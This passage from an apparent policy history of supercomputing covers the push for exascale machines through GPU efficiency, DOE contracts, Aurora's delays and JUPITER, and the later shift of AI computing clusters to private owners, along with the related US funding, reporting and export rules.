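The three American exascale machines get nearly all their speed from GPUs, unlike LineShine, which uses none. Their owners chose GPUs mainly to save electricity. In 2008, the expected power bill had seemed large enough to rule out exascale computers.

### The 20-megawatt target

In 2007 DARPA asked a panel of engineers what it would take to build an exaflop/s machine by 2015. The agency wanted the machine to use no more than 20 megawatts, which requires an efficiency of

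10^18 flop/s ÷ 20,000,000 watts = 50 gigaflop/s per watt

That allows 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The panel found in 2008 that a machine built from existing technology would need more than 600 megawatts. *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), from Oak Ridge's computing centre (OLCF), puts such a machine's electricity bill at over $600 million a year.

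Moving data was a larger part of the power problem than arithmetic. Peter Kogge, who led the panel, writes in *The Tops in Flops* (2011) that the arithmetic for one operation then took about 70 picojoules and that engineers could probably reduce this to between 5 and 10 within a decade. But each operation uses two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so it may have to move 192 bits. If all of them travelled to or from memory, a budget of 20 picojoules per operation would allow about 0.1 picojoules per bit and leave nothing for the arithmetic. Kogge estimated that a conventional design would still use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015, or 1 to 10 gigawatts for an exaflop/s.

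The panel therefore sketched a new design, mostly the work of Bill Dally, who later became Nvidia's chief scientist. Each chip had 742 simple cores running at a modest 1.5 billion cycles per second, with memory chips attached directly. The complete machine would have filled 583 racks and used 67 megawatts. That power estimate was optimistic because it assumed that programs would rarely need data from distant memory. A later study estimated about 500 megawatts. Kogge concluded that nobody could build a practical exaflop/s machine by 2015, and perhaps not for the foreseeable future.

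The DOE nevertheless adopted the power limit. A planning paper, *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, assumed a machine that cost less than $200 million, used less than 20 megawatts and arrived in 2018. The first exascale machine on the TOP500, Oak Ridge's Frontier, arrived in 2022 and cost about three times as much. The engineers did meet the efficiency target. According to TOP500 (2026), El Capitan sustains 60.94 gigaflop/s per watt, so it needs 16.4 megawatts per exaflop/s.

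This figure is from the Linpack test. On the HPCG test, El Capitan achieves only about 0.6 gigaflop/s per watt, assuming it draws about as much power as it does on Linpack.

### How GPUs save energy

An ordinary processor core is designed to finish one sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. It predicts which way branches will go, reorders instructions to avoid delays, and keeps recently used data in large caches. The circuits that do this use energy on every instruction, often more than the arithmetic itself.

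A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units. It saves energy by fetching and decoding each instruction once for a group of units, typically 32 or 64, which all execute it together. Vector processors save energy in much the same way. GPUs also save energy by running at fairly low clock speeds, and the large number of units makes up for the lower speed.

GPUs deal with slow memory by keeping many more calculations in progress than they have arithmetic units. When one group is waiting for data, the chip works on another. This keeps the units busy only if the program provides an enormous number of independent calculations.

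The third advantage is stacked memory. Makers stack several memory chips in the same package as the processor. The connections are short, so moving each bit takes less energy, and there is room for many more of them. In Aurora, Argonne National Laboratory's exascale machine, each GPU can read 3.27 terabytes per second from its stacked memory, according to *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025). Each general-purpose processor can read only 0.28 terabytes per second from ordinary memory. Each node has six GPUs and two general-purpose processors, so its GPU memory is about 35 times as fast in total as its ordinary memory.

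Stacked memory is too expensive for owners to buy much of it. El Capitan has about 45,000 processors with 128 gigabytes each, or 5.8 petabytes in all. That is about 0.002 bytes for every flop/s of peak speed, compared with 0.53 for ASCI Purple. Kogge had correctly warned that any exascale machine would be short of memory.

GPUs also created a lot of work for programmers. Diachin (2024), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, reports that restructuring a program to suit a GPU takes more effort than writing the GPU instructions. Moving only the slowest parts to the GPU is rarely enough. Suppose 95% of a program's running time goes to work that a GPU can do 50 times as fast, and the rest stays on the CPU. By Amdahl's law, the whole program runs 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/50) ≈ 14 times as fast, and the GPU is idle for most of that run.

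Nvidia, AMD and Intel each favour a different programming language for their GPUs. A team can write a version of its program for each, or add notes to ordinary code that tell the compiler which loops to send to the GPU. Many teams eventually chose instead to use software layers such as Kokkos and RAJA, which the weapons laboratories developed. A programmer writes a loop once, and the software turns it into instructions for whichever GPU the machine has.

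### Roadrunner, Titan and Summit

The DOE had already tried the idea at Los Alamos. Roadrunner, which IBM delivered in 2008, paired ordinary AMD processors with 12,960 Cell chips, a version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The Cell was not a GPU, but it saved energy in a similar way, with eight simple cores for arithmetic and one to manage them. Programmers had to write separate code for the AMD processor and for both kinds of Cell core, and move data between them by hand. Roadrunner sustained about 0.44 gigaflop/s per watt, which was high for the time. However, IBM stopped developing the Cell for supercomputers, so much of that programming work could not carry over to later machines. Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off in 2013.

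Oak Ridge took a safer route in 2012 with Titan, which replaced Jaguar in the same cabinets. Each of Titan's 18,688 nodes paired an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU. Titan was ten times as fast as Jaguar on Linpack but used only about a fifth more power. Its efficiency, 2.1 gigaflop/s per watt, was still well short of the exascale target. Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia estimated in 2014 that reaching the target would require making machines more than 20 times as efficient, which is consistent with Titan's figure.

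Summit followed at Oak Ridge in 2018. It had only 4,608 nodes, but each contained two IBM processors and six much faster Nvidia GPUs. With fewer, more powerful nodes, more of a program's data stayed inside a node and less crossed the network. Summit reached 148.6 petaflop/s using about 10 megawatts, or 14.7 gigaflop/s per watt. Nvidia had also given the GPUs special units for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, which it added for AI.

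### Development contracts and joint purchases

The DOE did not expect the market to produce efficient enough parts on its own. Like ASCI, it paid companies to develop them before ordering complete machines, but it started earlier and spread the money more widely. The table gives the public contribution to four rounds of contracts. The figures come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fast Forward*, Berkeley Lab's *$25.4 Million for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design* (2013) and a DOE announcement (2017).

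| Programme | Year | Public money | Companies | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | $62.5 million | 5 | Processors, memory and storage |
| DesignForward | 2013 | $25.4 million | 5 | Networks between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | 5 | Memory and complete nodes |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | 6 | Whole systems and their parts |

These contracts come to $445 million, less than the price of one exascale machine. Under PathForward, AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel and Nvidia had to pay at least 40% of their projects' costs, so the $258 million in public funding implies a total of at least $430 million. Kothe (2025), the project's former director, puts the final public contribution at over $280 million and the companies' share at 40% to 50% in the retrospective *Exascale Computing Project*.

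Cost sharing put companies' own money at risk, which gave them a reason to propose technology they could sell elsewhere. Several results reached the market. DesignForward and PathForward helped Cray develop Slingshot, the network in all three American exascale machines. AMD worked on combining processors, GPUs and stacked memory. A storage project that began under FastForward became the basis of Aurora's main data store. The programme was meant to take risks, and other research came too early or led nowhere.

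It is harder to say how much of the gain in efficiency came from public money, because chip factories were still making transistors smaller and AI sales gave Nvidia ample reason to improve its GPUs anyway. The contracts probably mattered most to AMD, which was losing money when the first ones were awarded and had sold few GPUs for scientific work.

The Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore laboratories also formed a group called CORAL to buy machines together, which let them negotiate jointly with suppliers, share development costs and avoid three separate competitions. In November 2014 the Department of Energy (2014) announced $325 million for Summit and Sierra, a similar machine at Livermore. Argonne ordered Aurora from Intel instead, so that the department would not depend on one design.

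A second CORAL competition, worth up to $1.8 billion for at least two exascale machines, began in April 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018). insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018) gives the terms for each machine as at least 1,300 petaflop/s, up to 40 megawatts, and an expected price of $400 million to $600 million. A machine that just met the speed and power requirements would deliver 32.5 gigaflop/s per watt, so the department had stopped insisting on the original target, although it still preferred a lower power bill. Cray won both main contracts, each worth about $600 million, with machines that used AMD's chips.

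### What the Exascale Computing Project did

In 2016 the DOE started the Exascale Computing Project (ECP) to write software for exascale machines while companies were still designing the hardware. The department had learned from ASCI that a fast machine is little use without programs that can run on it. *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting* (Diachin, 2023) gives the project's size as $1.8 billion, 15 laboratories and about 1,000 participants. The budget included PathForward but not the machines themselves.

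The project's leaders chose 25 applications from about 150 proposals. The applications covered subjects ranging from nuclear reactors and wind farms to earthquakes and cancer. About 250 other people worked on 70 shared libraries and tools, according to Heroux (2023), who led that part of the project. A team modelling wind turbines, for instance, could use an equation solver that another team had already adapted to GPUs. Six other groups wrote software for methods that many applications shared, such as using a finer mesh only where the physics requires it.

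The government managed the ECP much like the construction of a building, with fixed milestones and a formal test of success in each area. The table shows the minimum targets and Kothe's final results.

| Area | Minimum target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 applications that had to run faster | At least 50 times the 2016 performance in half of them | 10 succeeded |
| 14 applications that had to do something new | Half complete a chosen exascale problem | 12 succeeded |
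| 76 software products | 34 of 68 points for use in other software or at computing centres | 63.5 points |
| 267 milestones for companies | 80% completed | All completed |

The minimum targets were undemanding, since they could have been met even if half the applications had failed. The factor of 50 was also less ambitious than it sounds, because in 2017 the DOE expected exascale machines to be at least 50 times as fast as the best American computers of the day. An application that improved 50-fold had kept pace with the hardware, which was difficult on GPUs, but had not necessarily become more efficient.

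Several applications did much better. WarpX, which simulates plasma-based particle accelerators, performed more than 500 times as well on Frontier as its 2016 equivalent. It could simulate, in three dimensions, tens of the consecutive stages in which these accelerators boost particles, rather than a single stage. EXAALT, which follows individual atoms in materials for fusion reactors, improved by a factor of about 398. Better hardware can explain only part of these gains, so the rest must have come from new methods and programming. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because each team had its own measure of useful work. Diachin reports that the first nine applications to pass improved by factors of 70 to 3,467.

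Kothe had reason to defend the ECP, but he is candid about its faults. In 2016 and 2017 the DOE moved a large amount of money from its ordinary computing research into the project, which disrupted the work of many staff. Unnecessary project rules may have added about 10% to the cost and time. The project's leaders spent most of the two or three months before each major review preparing for it. Kothe also says that Congress and the White House budget office liked the measurable goals. The project had seven years of stable funding, which was unusual for scientific software and may have depended on the paperwork.

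AI received less than 5% of the project's money. Persuading the department to support even a small effort took six months, and the effort began with $500,000 for each of eight laboratories. Kothe calls the limited spending on AI a missed opportunity but would not have wanted to cut other work to pay for more. By the end of the project, four teams were combining AI with simulations on Frontier. One trained models of tungsten alloys for fusion reactors in a day, a job that had previously taken weeks.

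The more serious complaint is that the ECP ended in 2024 with what Kothe calls "no formal next phase". Its software needs constant maintenance, because each new GPU brings different compilers, instructions and faults. ASCAC (2020), a report by the department's own advisers on which parts of the ECP should continue, had recommended a permanent shared programme to look after the software. Volunteers and smaller awards have kept some of the work going, and Diachin counts more than 120 packages in E4S, a tested collection that other agencies also use. But the government spent years recruiting and training about 1,000 people and then left many of them to find new funding. ASCI's successor has an annual budget for maintaining weapons codes, and the ECP's leaders had asked for something similar.

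### Frontier and El Capitan

Oak Ridge ordered Frontier from Cray in May 2019, and HPE took over the contract when it bought Cray later that year. OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists about 9,400 nodes, each with one AMD processor and four AMD GPUs. Getting so many parts to work together was difficult. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*, a team member recalls that six months before the record run they had installed the machine "but couldn't keep it running". A week before the run, they still doubted they would succeed. Frontier reached 1.1 exaflop/s in May 2022, but ECP teams could not use the whole system until April 2023.

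El Capitan, at Livermore, uses a newer AMD chip that combines general-purpose cores and a GPU in one package. They share stacked memory, which avoids the copying that slowed machines such as Tianhe-1A. El Capitan took first place in November 2024 and kept it until LineShine appeared. After a short period of open research, the weapons programme took the machine over for classified work.

The table compares the exascale machines that use GPUs. Speeds and power are from the latest TOP500 results.

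| Machine | First exaflop/s result on the list | Makers of the computer and its GPUs | Linpack, exaflop/s | Share of peak | Power, megawatts | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | May 2022 | HPE, AMD | 1.353 | 66% | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | May 2024 | Intel with HPE, Intel | 1.012 | 51% | 38.7 | 26 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | HPE, AMD | 1.809 | 64% | 29.7 | 61 |
| JUPITER Booster | November 2025 | Eviden, Nvidia | 1.000 | 82% | 15.8 | 63 |

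Only JUPITER uses less than 20 megawatts in total. Frontier and El Capitan use more because they are faster than one exaflop/s. At exactly that speed, both would stay within the 20-megawatt limit, but Aurora would need almost twice as much.

### Aurora's redesign and delay

Aurora was supposed to be the first of these machines. Intel and Argonne announced the original design in April 2015. It was to use 50,000 of Intel's planned Knights Hill chips, reach a peak of 180 petaflop/s and cost $200 million. According to The Next Platform, delivery was due at the end of 2018. Knights Hill belonged to the Xeon Phi family that China had used in Tianhe-2. Intel had trouble with the manufacturing process and cancelled the chip in 2017.

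The DOE kept Intel as the supplier and asked for an exascale machine by 2021. Argonne National Laboratory put the new contract at more than $500 million. The revised Aurora depended on Ponte Vecchio, Intel's first large GPU for data centres, which had over 100 billion transistors spread across many pieces of silicon. In July 2020 Intel admitted that its next manufacturing process was also late. The department then confirmed that Frontier would come first, according to DatacenterDynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*.

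Intel finished installing Aurora in June 2023. It has 10,624 nodes and 63,744 GPUs, and almost 85,000 adaptors connect them to the network. The adaptors and other hardware were still causing trouble in May 2024, when it passed an exaflop/s using 87% of its nodes. By then Argonne had waited more than five years beyond the original date.

The laboratory did get much more computing power for its money, since the peak speed rose elevenfold while the price rose two and a half times. Intel wrote off $300 million on the contract in 2021. But Aurora is expensive to run. At Frontier's efficiency, it would need about 18 megawatts instead of 39, saving about $18 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Intel also cancelled Ponte Vecchio's successor in March 2023, before Aurora was complete. Scientists who had tuned their programs closely to the chip faced the same problem as Roadrunner's users,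 though those who had used Kokkos or similar software had less to rewrite.

Development contracts could not have prevented Aurora's troubles, because such contracts help engineers design chips and the troubles began in the factories. Intel had received more from the first FastForward round than any other company, nearly $19 million, or $27 million including a storage firm that it bought. Intel designed Aurora's chips, made most of them and was also the main contractor, so one failure affected the whole project. AMD had its chips made by TSMC, whose factories were on schedule.

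The department limited the damage by using more than one supplier. TOP500's *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be America's First Exascale System* describes the original Aurora as a counterweight to Summit and Sierra, which both arrived in 2018 as planned. Without a separate order from AMD and Cray, the United States would have had no exascale machine until 2024. Argonne benefited less than the national programme, because its users had to manage with smaller computers in the meantime.

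### EuroHPC and JUPITER

European governments had mostly bought supercomputers separately, and none wanted to pay for an exascale machine alone. In 2018 the European Union and a group of countries set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking to buy machines together. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) describes a plan for two smaller machines, followed by two exascale ones in 2024 or 2025. The smaller machines included LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and both reached the top ten.

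JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is the first of the two exascale machines. It cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Its main section, the Booster, has about 23,500 Nvidia chips that each combine a general-purpose processor with a GPU. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) lists it at 1.000 exaflop/s in November 2025, just within the planned period. The second machine, which is going to France, was still not on the list a year later.

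EuroHPC and CORAL both pool money to negotiate larger orders, but their buyers have different interests. The American laboratories belong to one department, which can put each machine where it is needed. EuroHPC has to satisfy many governments, so it places machines in several countries and divides the computing time between the EU and the states that paid. This helps smaller countries that could not have bought such a machine themselves, but it divides the money among more machines.

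Europe also wanted its own chips. The plan for JUPITER included a smaller section with Rhea, a processor from the French company SiPearl, but Rhea was years late, and the Booster gets all its speed from American chips. Buying Nvidia's chip turned out to be sensible because the company was already selling it to many customers, so Jülich avoided a delay like Aurora's and got the most efficient of the four machines. The purchase did little to reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers, although the French company Eviden built the computer.

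### Fewer makers, and chips designed for AI

American purchasing has not preserved much competition among builders either. PathForward supported six companies, but HPE soon bought Cray, and IBM, which had built Summit and Sierra, won none of the exascale orders. HPE built five of the ten fastest machines on the November 2026 list and supplied the network for a sixth, Aurora. Few companies may therefore be able to bid on very large government orders in the future.

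The market for chips is somewhat healthier. Nvidia had almost no rival in GPUs for science when Summit appeared. Through Frontier, AMD gained a demanding first customer for a large system, and later customers included Eni. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports a large rise in AMD's share, but that share includes systems that use only its CPUs, so it overstates AMD's success with GPUs.

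Government buyers also have less influence over chip design. An exascale laboratory needs tens of thousands of GPUs with fast double-precision arithmetic, but AI companies buy far more GPUs and want low-precision arithmetic. Circuits for one kind of arithmetic leave less space on the chip for the other. The double-precision peak of Nvidia's GPUs fell from 67 teraflop/s in the H100 to about 40 in the B200 of 2024, and to little more than 1 in the B300, a version for AI. A machine built from B300s would be very fast for AI but would score poorly on Linpack.

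How much this would harm science depends on the program. The B300's memory delivers about 8 terabytes per second. The HPCG test needs 6 bytes per operation, so that allows 1.3 trillion operations per second, roughly what the chip's few double-precision units can do. Programs like HPCG left most of the double-precision units in earlier GPUs idle, and they benefit more from faster memory than from more of these units. Programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number, such as many in chemistry and materials science, would lose much more.

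Software may be able to recover some of the loss. A program can split each 64-bit number into several shorter ones, multiply the pieces on the units meant for AI, and add up the results to recover the full precision. This works well for multiplying large matrices, which is most of what Linpack does, but helps much less with calculations that don't take that form. The ECP paid for research on mixing levels of precision, and Kothe thinks ordinary simulations still need more of it.

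Kothe also regrets that the DOE did not follow PathForward with another round, which could have supported features that AI customers don't ask for. AMD still plans a GPU with full double-precision hardware for Discovery, an Oak Ridge machine that the department ordered in 2025 along with an AI system called Lux.

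## Government and private AI clusters since 2022

In 2019 the most powerful computer for training AI models was Oak Ridge's Summit, a public machine built for science. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI had built to develop its own models. It is unrelated to the wartime codebreaking machine of the same name. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that Summit's hardware cost $200 million and Colossus's $7 billion. Summit had about 28,000 GPUs and needed 13 megawatts, while Colossus had 200,000 and needed about 300 megawatts. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit.

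### Who owns the clusters

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest belonged to mixed projects, including private ones that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

The researchers searched the web for announcements, added TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and checked each system by hand. They counted a system only if it was on one campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI machine at the time. The ownership shares cover 470 systems and are weighted by each system's theoretical peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

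The dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. It covers about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the public share in 2025 was probably lower than 15%. The same bias may have made companies look smaller than they were in 2019, since Google, for example, rarely described its clusters. The shift to private ownership is too large for this bias to explain fully, but the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

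Governments kept buying supercomputers. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, three times as much as Summit. But the leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. At those rates, the speed of company machines relative to public ones increases about eightfold in six years. Companies could justify the expense because they expected to sell what the machines produced.

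Epoch AI, where three of the study's four authors worked, has since estimated ownership differently, starting from the number of chips sold. *AI Chip Owners* assigns these chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The method can count chips in unannounced clusters, but it leaves out chips smuggled into China.

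Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. In November 2026 it listed Colossus 2, also in Memphis, as the largest site, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, as xAI's business was renamed after SpaceX bought it. El Capitan has 22% of the performance of the first Colossus, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 is roughly 25 times as powerful for AI work. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists a company as the owner of each site that has set a new record in that time.

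The organizations that use AI clusters are often not the ones that own them. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Governments and universities can rent it too, so the share of clusters they own understates the computing power they can use. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips even briefly is too expensive for most academic researchers. That expense is the main practical argument for public AI clusters.

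### Why AI speeds look so large

The DOE plans two such clusters at Argonne, called Solstice and Equinox. Verdict, a business news site, reports that Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000, and that together they will deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the Linpack speeds in the TOP500 list, because the two measure different kinds of arithmetic.

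Dividing the advertised speed by the number of GPUs gives

2,200 exaflop/s ÷ 110,000 = 20 petaflop/s per GPU

This matches Nvidia's figure for a Blackwell GPU working with 4-bit numbers, each of which can have only 16 values. The figure also assumes that the program uses a feature called sparsity. If a developer sets half the numbers in a model to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them. The advertised speed includes the skipped operations, which doubles it.

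The table shows the theoretical peak of the same 110,000 GPUs in different kinds of arithmetic, using Nvidia's specifications for an early Blackwell model.

| Arithmetic | Per GPU, petaflop/s | All GPUs, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, counting skipped operations | 20 | 2,200 |
| 4-bit | 10 | 1,100 |
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 275 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 0.04 | 4.4 |

Microsoft's Eagle reaches about 66% of its peak on Linpack. At the same efficiency, the two Argonne machines would together sustain about 2.9 exaflop/s, which is about a third more than LineShine and 15% of the TOP500 total. If Argonne receives the later B300 version of Blackwell, which has few double-precision units, the machines would sustain less than a tenth of that.

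No single conversion factor relates a computer's speed in AI training to its speed in scientific simulation. A developer training a large model may use 16-bit numbers for some steps and 8-bit numbers for others, while a climate modeller may be limited by memory speed and gain nothing from faster arithmetic. A government that announces "AI exaflops" should at least state the numerical precision and exclude skipped operations from the total.

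### The Energy Department's partnerships

The DOE announced Solstice and Equinox at Argonne in October 2025, the same week as Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge. It is buying Discovery through its usual competitive process and acquiring the other three through what it calls a new partnership model.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main companies | Arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Partnership | Running |
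| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | Competitive purchase | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Partnership | Expected during 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | Partnership | Planned, to follow Equinox |

In a partnership, the Department of Energy and the companies both invest in the machine and both use it. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion. It does not break that sum down by machine or between the government and the companies. A department official told Reuters at the time that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and the two sides would share the computing power. The announcement also does not specify who will own Lux or how much of its time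 AMD can use or sell.

WWT's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers* describes the same sharing of investment and computing power for Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and the cloud provider Oracle as partners. According to Control Design's *Department of Energy plans largest AI supercomputer*, the partners were to give the department's researchers AI computing immediately, while construction began on Equinox. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) presented slides that show Equinox as an example of computing power gained through such partnerships.

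The department's earlier exascale purchases were slower and more open. Companies competed to meet published requirements, and Frontier passed an exaflop/s four years after the competition began. The department had already chosen a supplier when it announced Lux, and it said that partnerships could cut the time needed from years to months. It expected Lux in early 2026. That November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that the machine was live, so it seems to have taken about a year.

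A year is still quick, but the partnership is only part of the reason. AMD was already selling the GPU used in Lux, whereas Frontier depended on chips that did not exist when the department asked for bids. A competition for a finished product could also have been fairly fast. Without a competition, outsiders cannot tell whether another company would have offered a better machine or a larger share of the computing time.

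The argument for this arrangement is strong. AI chips lose value quickly, so a laboratory that spends four years on a purchase may get an obsolete design. A company that keeps part of the machine has a reason to install it promptly and maintain it. Manufacturers have accepted some of the risk before. Cray Research lent its first computer to Los Alamos, for example, but did not expect to share the machine afterwards.

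The weapons laboratories have kept closer to the older approach of helping a manufacturer design a machine. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two computers HPE will build for Los Alamos, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open research. The partnership model would not suit Mission, because a company could hardly share a classified machine. Both computers will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a combination of CPUs and GPUs that Nvidia sells mainly for AI, which leaves Los Alamos dependent on a design made for much larger customers.

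### The Genesis Mission and its money

The partnerships became part of a wider programme in November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. Its aim is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The DOE leads the work and is building a shared platform of scientific data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. A researcher could, for example, use an AI model to propose new materials, a supercomputer to simulate them, and robots to make the promising ones.

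The Genesis Mission's headline sums are hard to compare with the price of a computer. In July 2026 the White House announced commitments of more than $5 billion from more than 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to AI models, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Microsoft's contribution is $60 million. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that $40 million of this is cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years, and the rest is engineering and support. A company can value such credits at its usual prices, although they cost it less to provide.

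Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the DOE's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, about a fifteenth of the estimated hardware cost of the first Colossus. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels until lawmakers agree. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting its impact.

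Critics suspect that the mission takes money from other research. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds. There is evidence that much of the money is not new. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from IFP, a think tank that follows science policy, reports that the DOE had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited applications for another $294 million. Most of this came from the department's regular budget, including funds for its Office of Science and for research that the laboratories choose themselves.

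Spending an existing budget on Genesis does not necessarily take money from other scientists, because a fusion project that already used AI could have received much the same grant under the new name. But other scientists are more likely to lose funding when the total budget is shrinking. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* presents the programme as part of an effort to move money towards AI and individual researchers and away from institutions such as universities. The department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in its first large round. To settle the dispute, the department would need to publish what each office supported before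 and after the mission began.

According to AIP, a publisher of science policy news, the Democratic representative Deborah Ross welcomed the Genesis mission but also warned that cuts to the DOE would harm it. The administration had proposed a 7% cut to the 2026 budget of the DOE's Office of Science, which runs many of the computers and instruments Genesis depends on.

### Other governments' clusters

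The European Union also wants companies to pay for most of its largest AI machines, but it planned to choose those companies through public calls. In 2025 the European Commission proposed building up to five "AI gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER, but would still be far smaller than Colossus 2. The Commission aimed to raise €20 billion for the project. The EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computers, participating countries would at least match this, and private investors would provide most of the rest. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which shows demand for subsidies but not that investors will pay their share.

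Britain bought smaller clusters outright and gives researchers time on them. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tally, lists it at about 21 AI exaflops and a second cluster, Dawn at Cambridge, at about one. On the Linpack benchmark, Isambard-AI sustains 0.2165 exaflop/s, about a hundredth of its advertised AI speed. The government's goal of 420 AI exaflops by 2030 would require about 106,000 H100s at the tally's conversion rate, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

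Under Britain's approach, the government pays the whole cost of the machines and public researchers have full use of them. The American partnerships can provide larger clusters for the same public money, but public researchers have to share them.

### The American reporting duty

Governments that no longer own the leading machines also know less about them. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required American companies to report their largest AI projects. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It set two main thresholds:

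- A company had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including its security measures and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.
- A company had to report the location and total power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if it stood in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

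The first threshold applies to the total computation used in a training run, and the second to the speed of a cluster. A cluster running at exactly the second threshold would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the first. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs sustain about 40% of peak speed, which would extend the time to 29 days. The two thresholds were therefore reasonably consistent, since a company could train a reportable model on a cluster of that size in about a month.

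The cluster limit was ambiguous because the order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. A cluster therefore needed 101,000 H100s to reach the limit with 16-bit numbers but 51,000 with 8-bit numbers, so a company with 60,000 could have argued that its cluster was above or below the limit.

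The Commerce Department proposed regular quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became final. His administration regarded the order as a burden on innovation. Reporting probably cost little compared with a cluster, though companies also worried about giving the government commercial secrets. Pilz and colleagues mention mandatory reporting as one option for governments, which increasingly lack data on AI clusters in their own countries.

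Other jurisdictions still set thresholds for training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and a 2025 California law sets duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Neither law requires owners to report a large cluster simply because of its size.

### Controlling the chips

American export rules for AI chips use a measure called total processing performance:

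TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8). Like the old MTOPS rating, the formula adjusts speed for the length of the numbers, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order. It still leaves out memory speed, so officials now sometimes set a separate limit for that.

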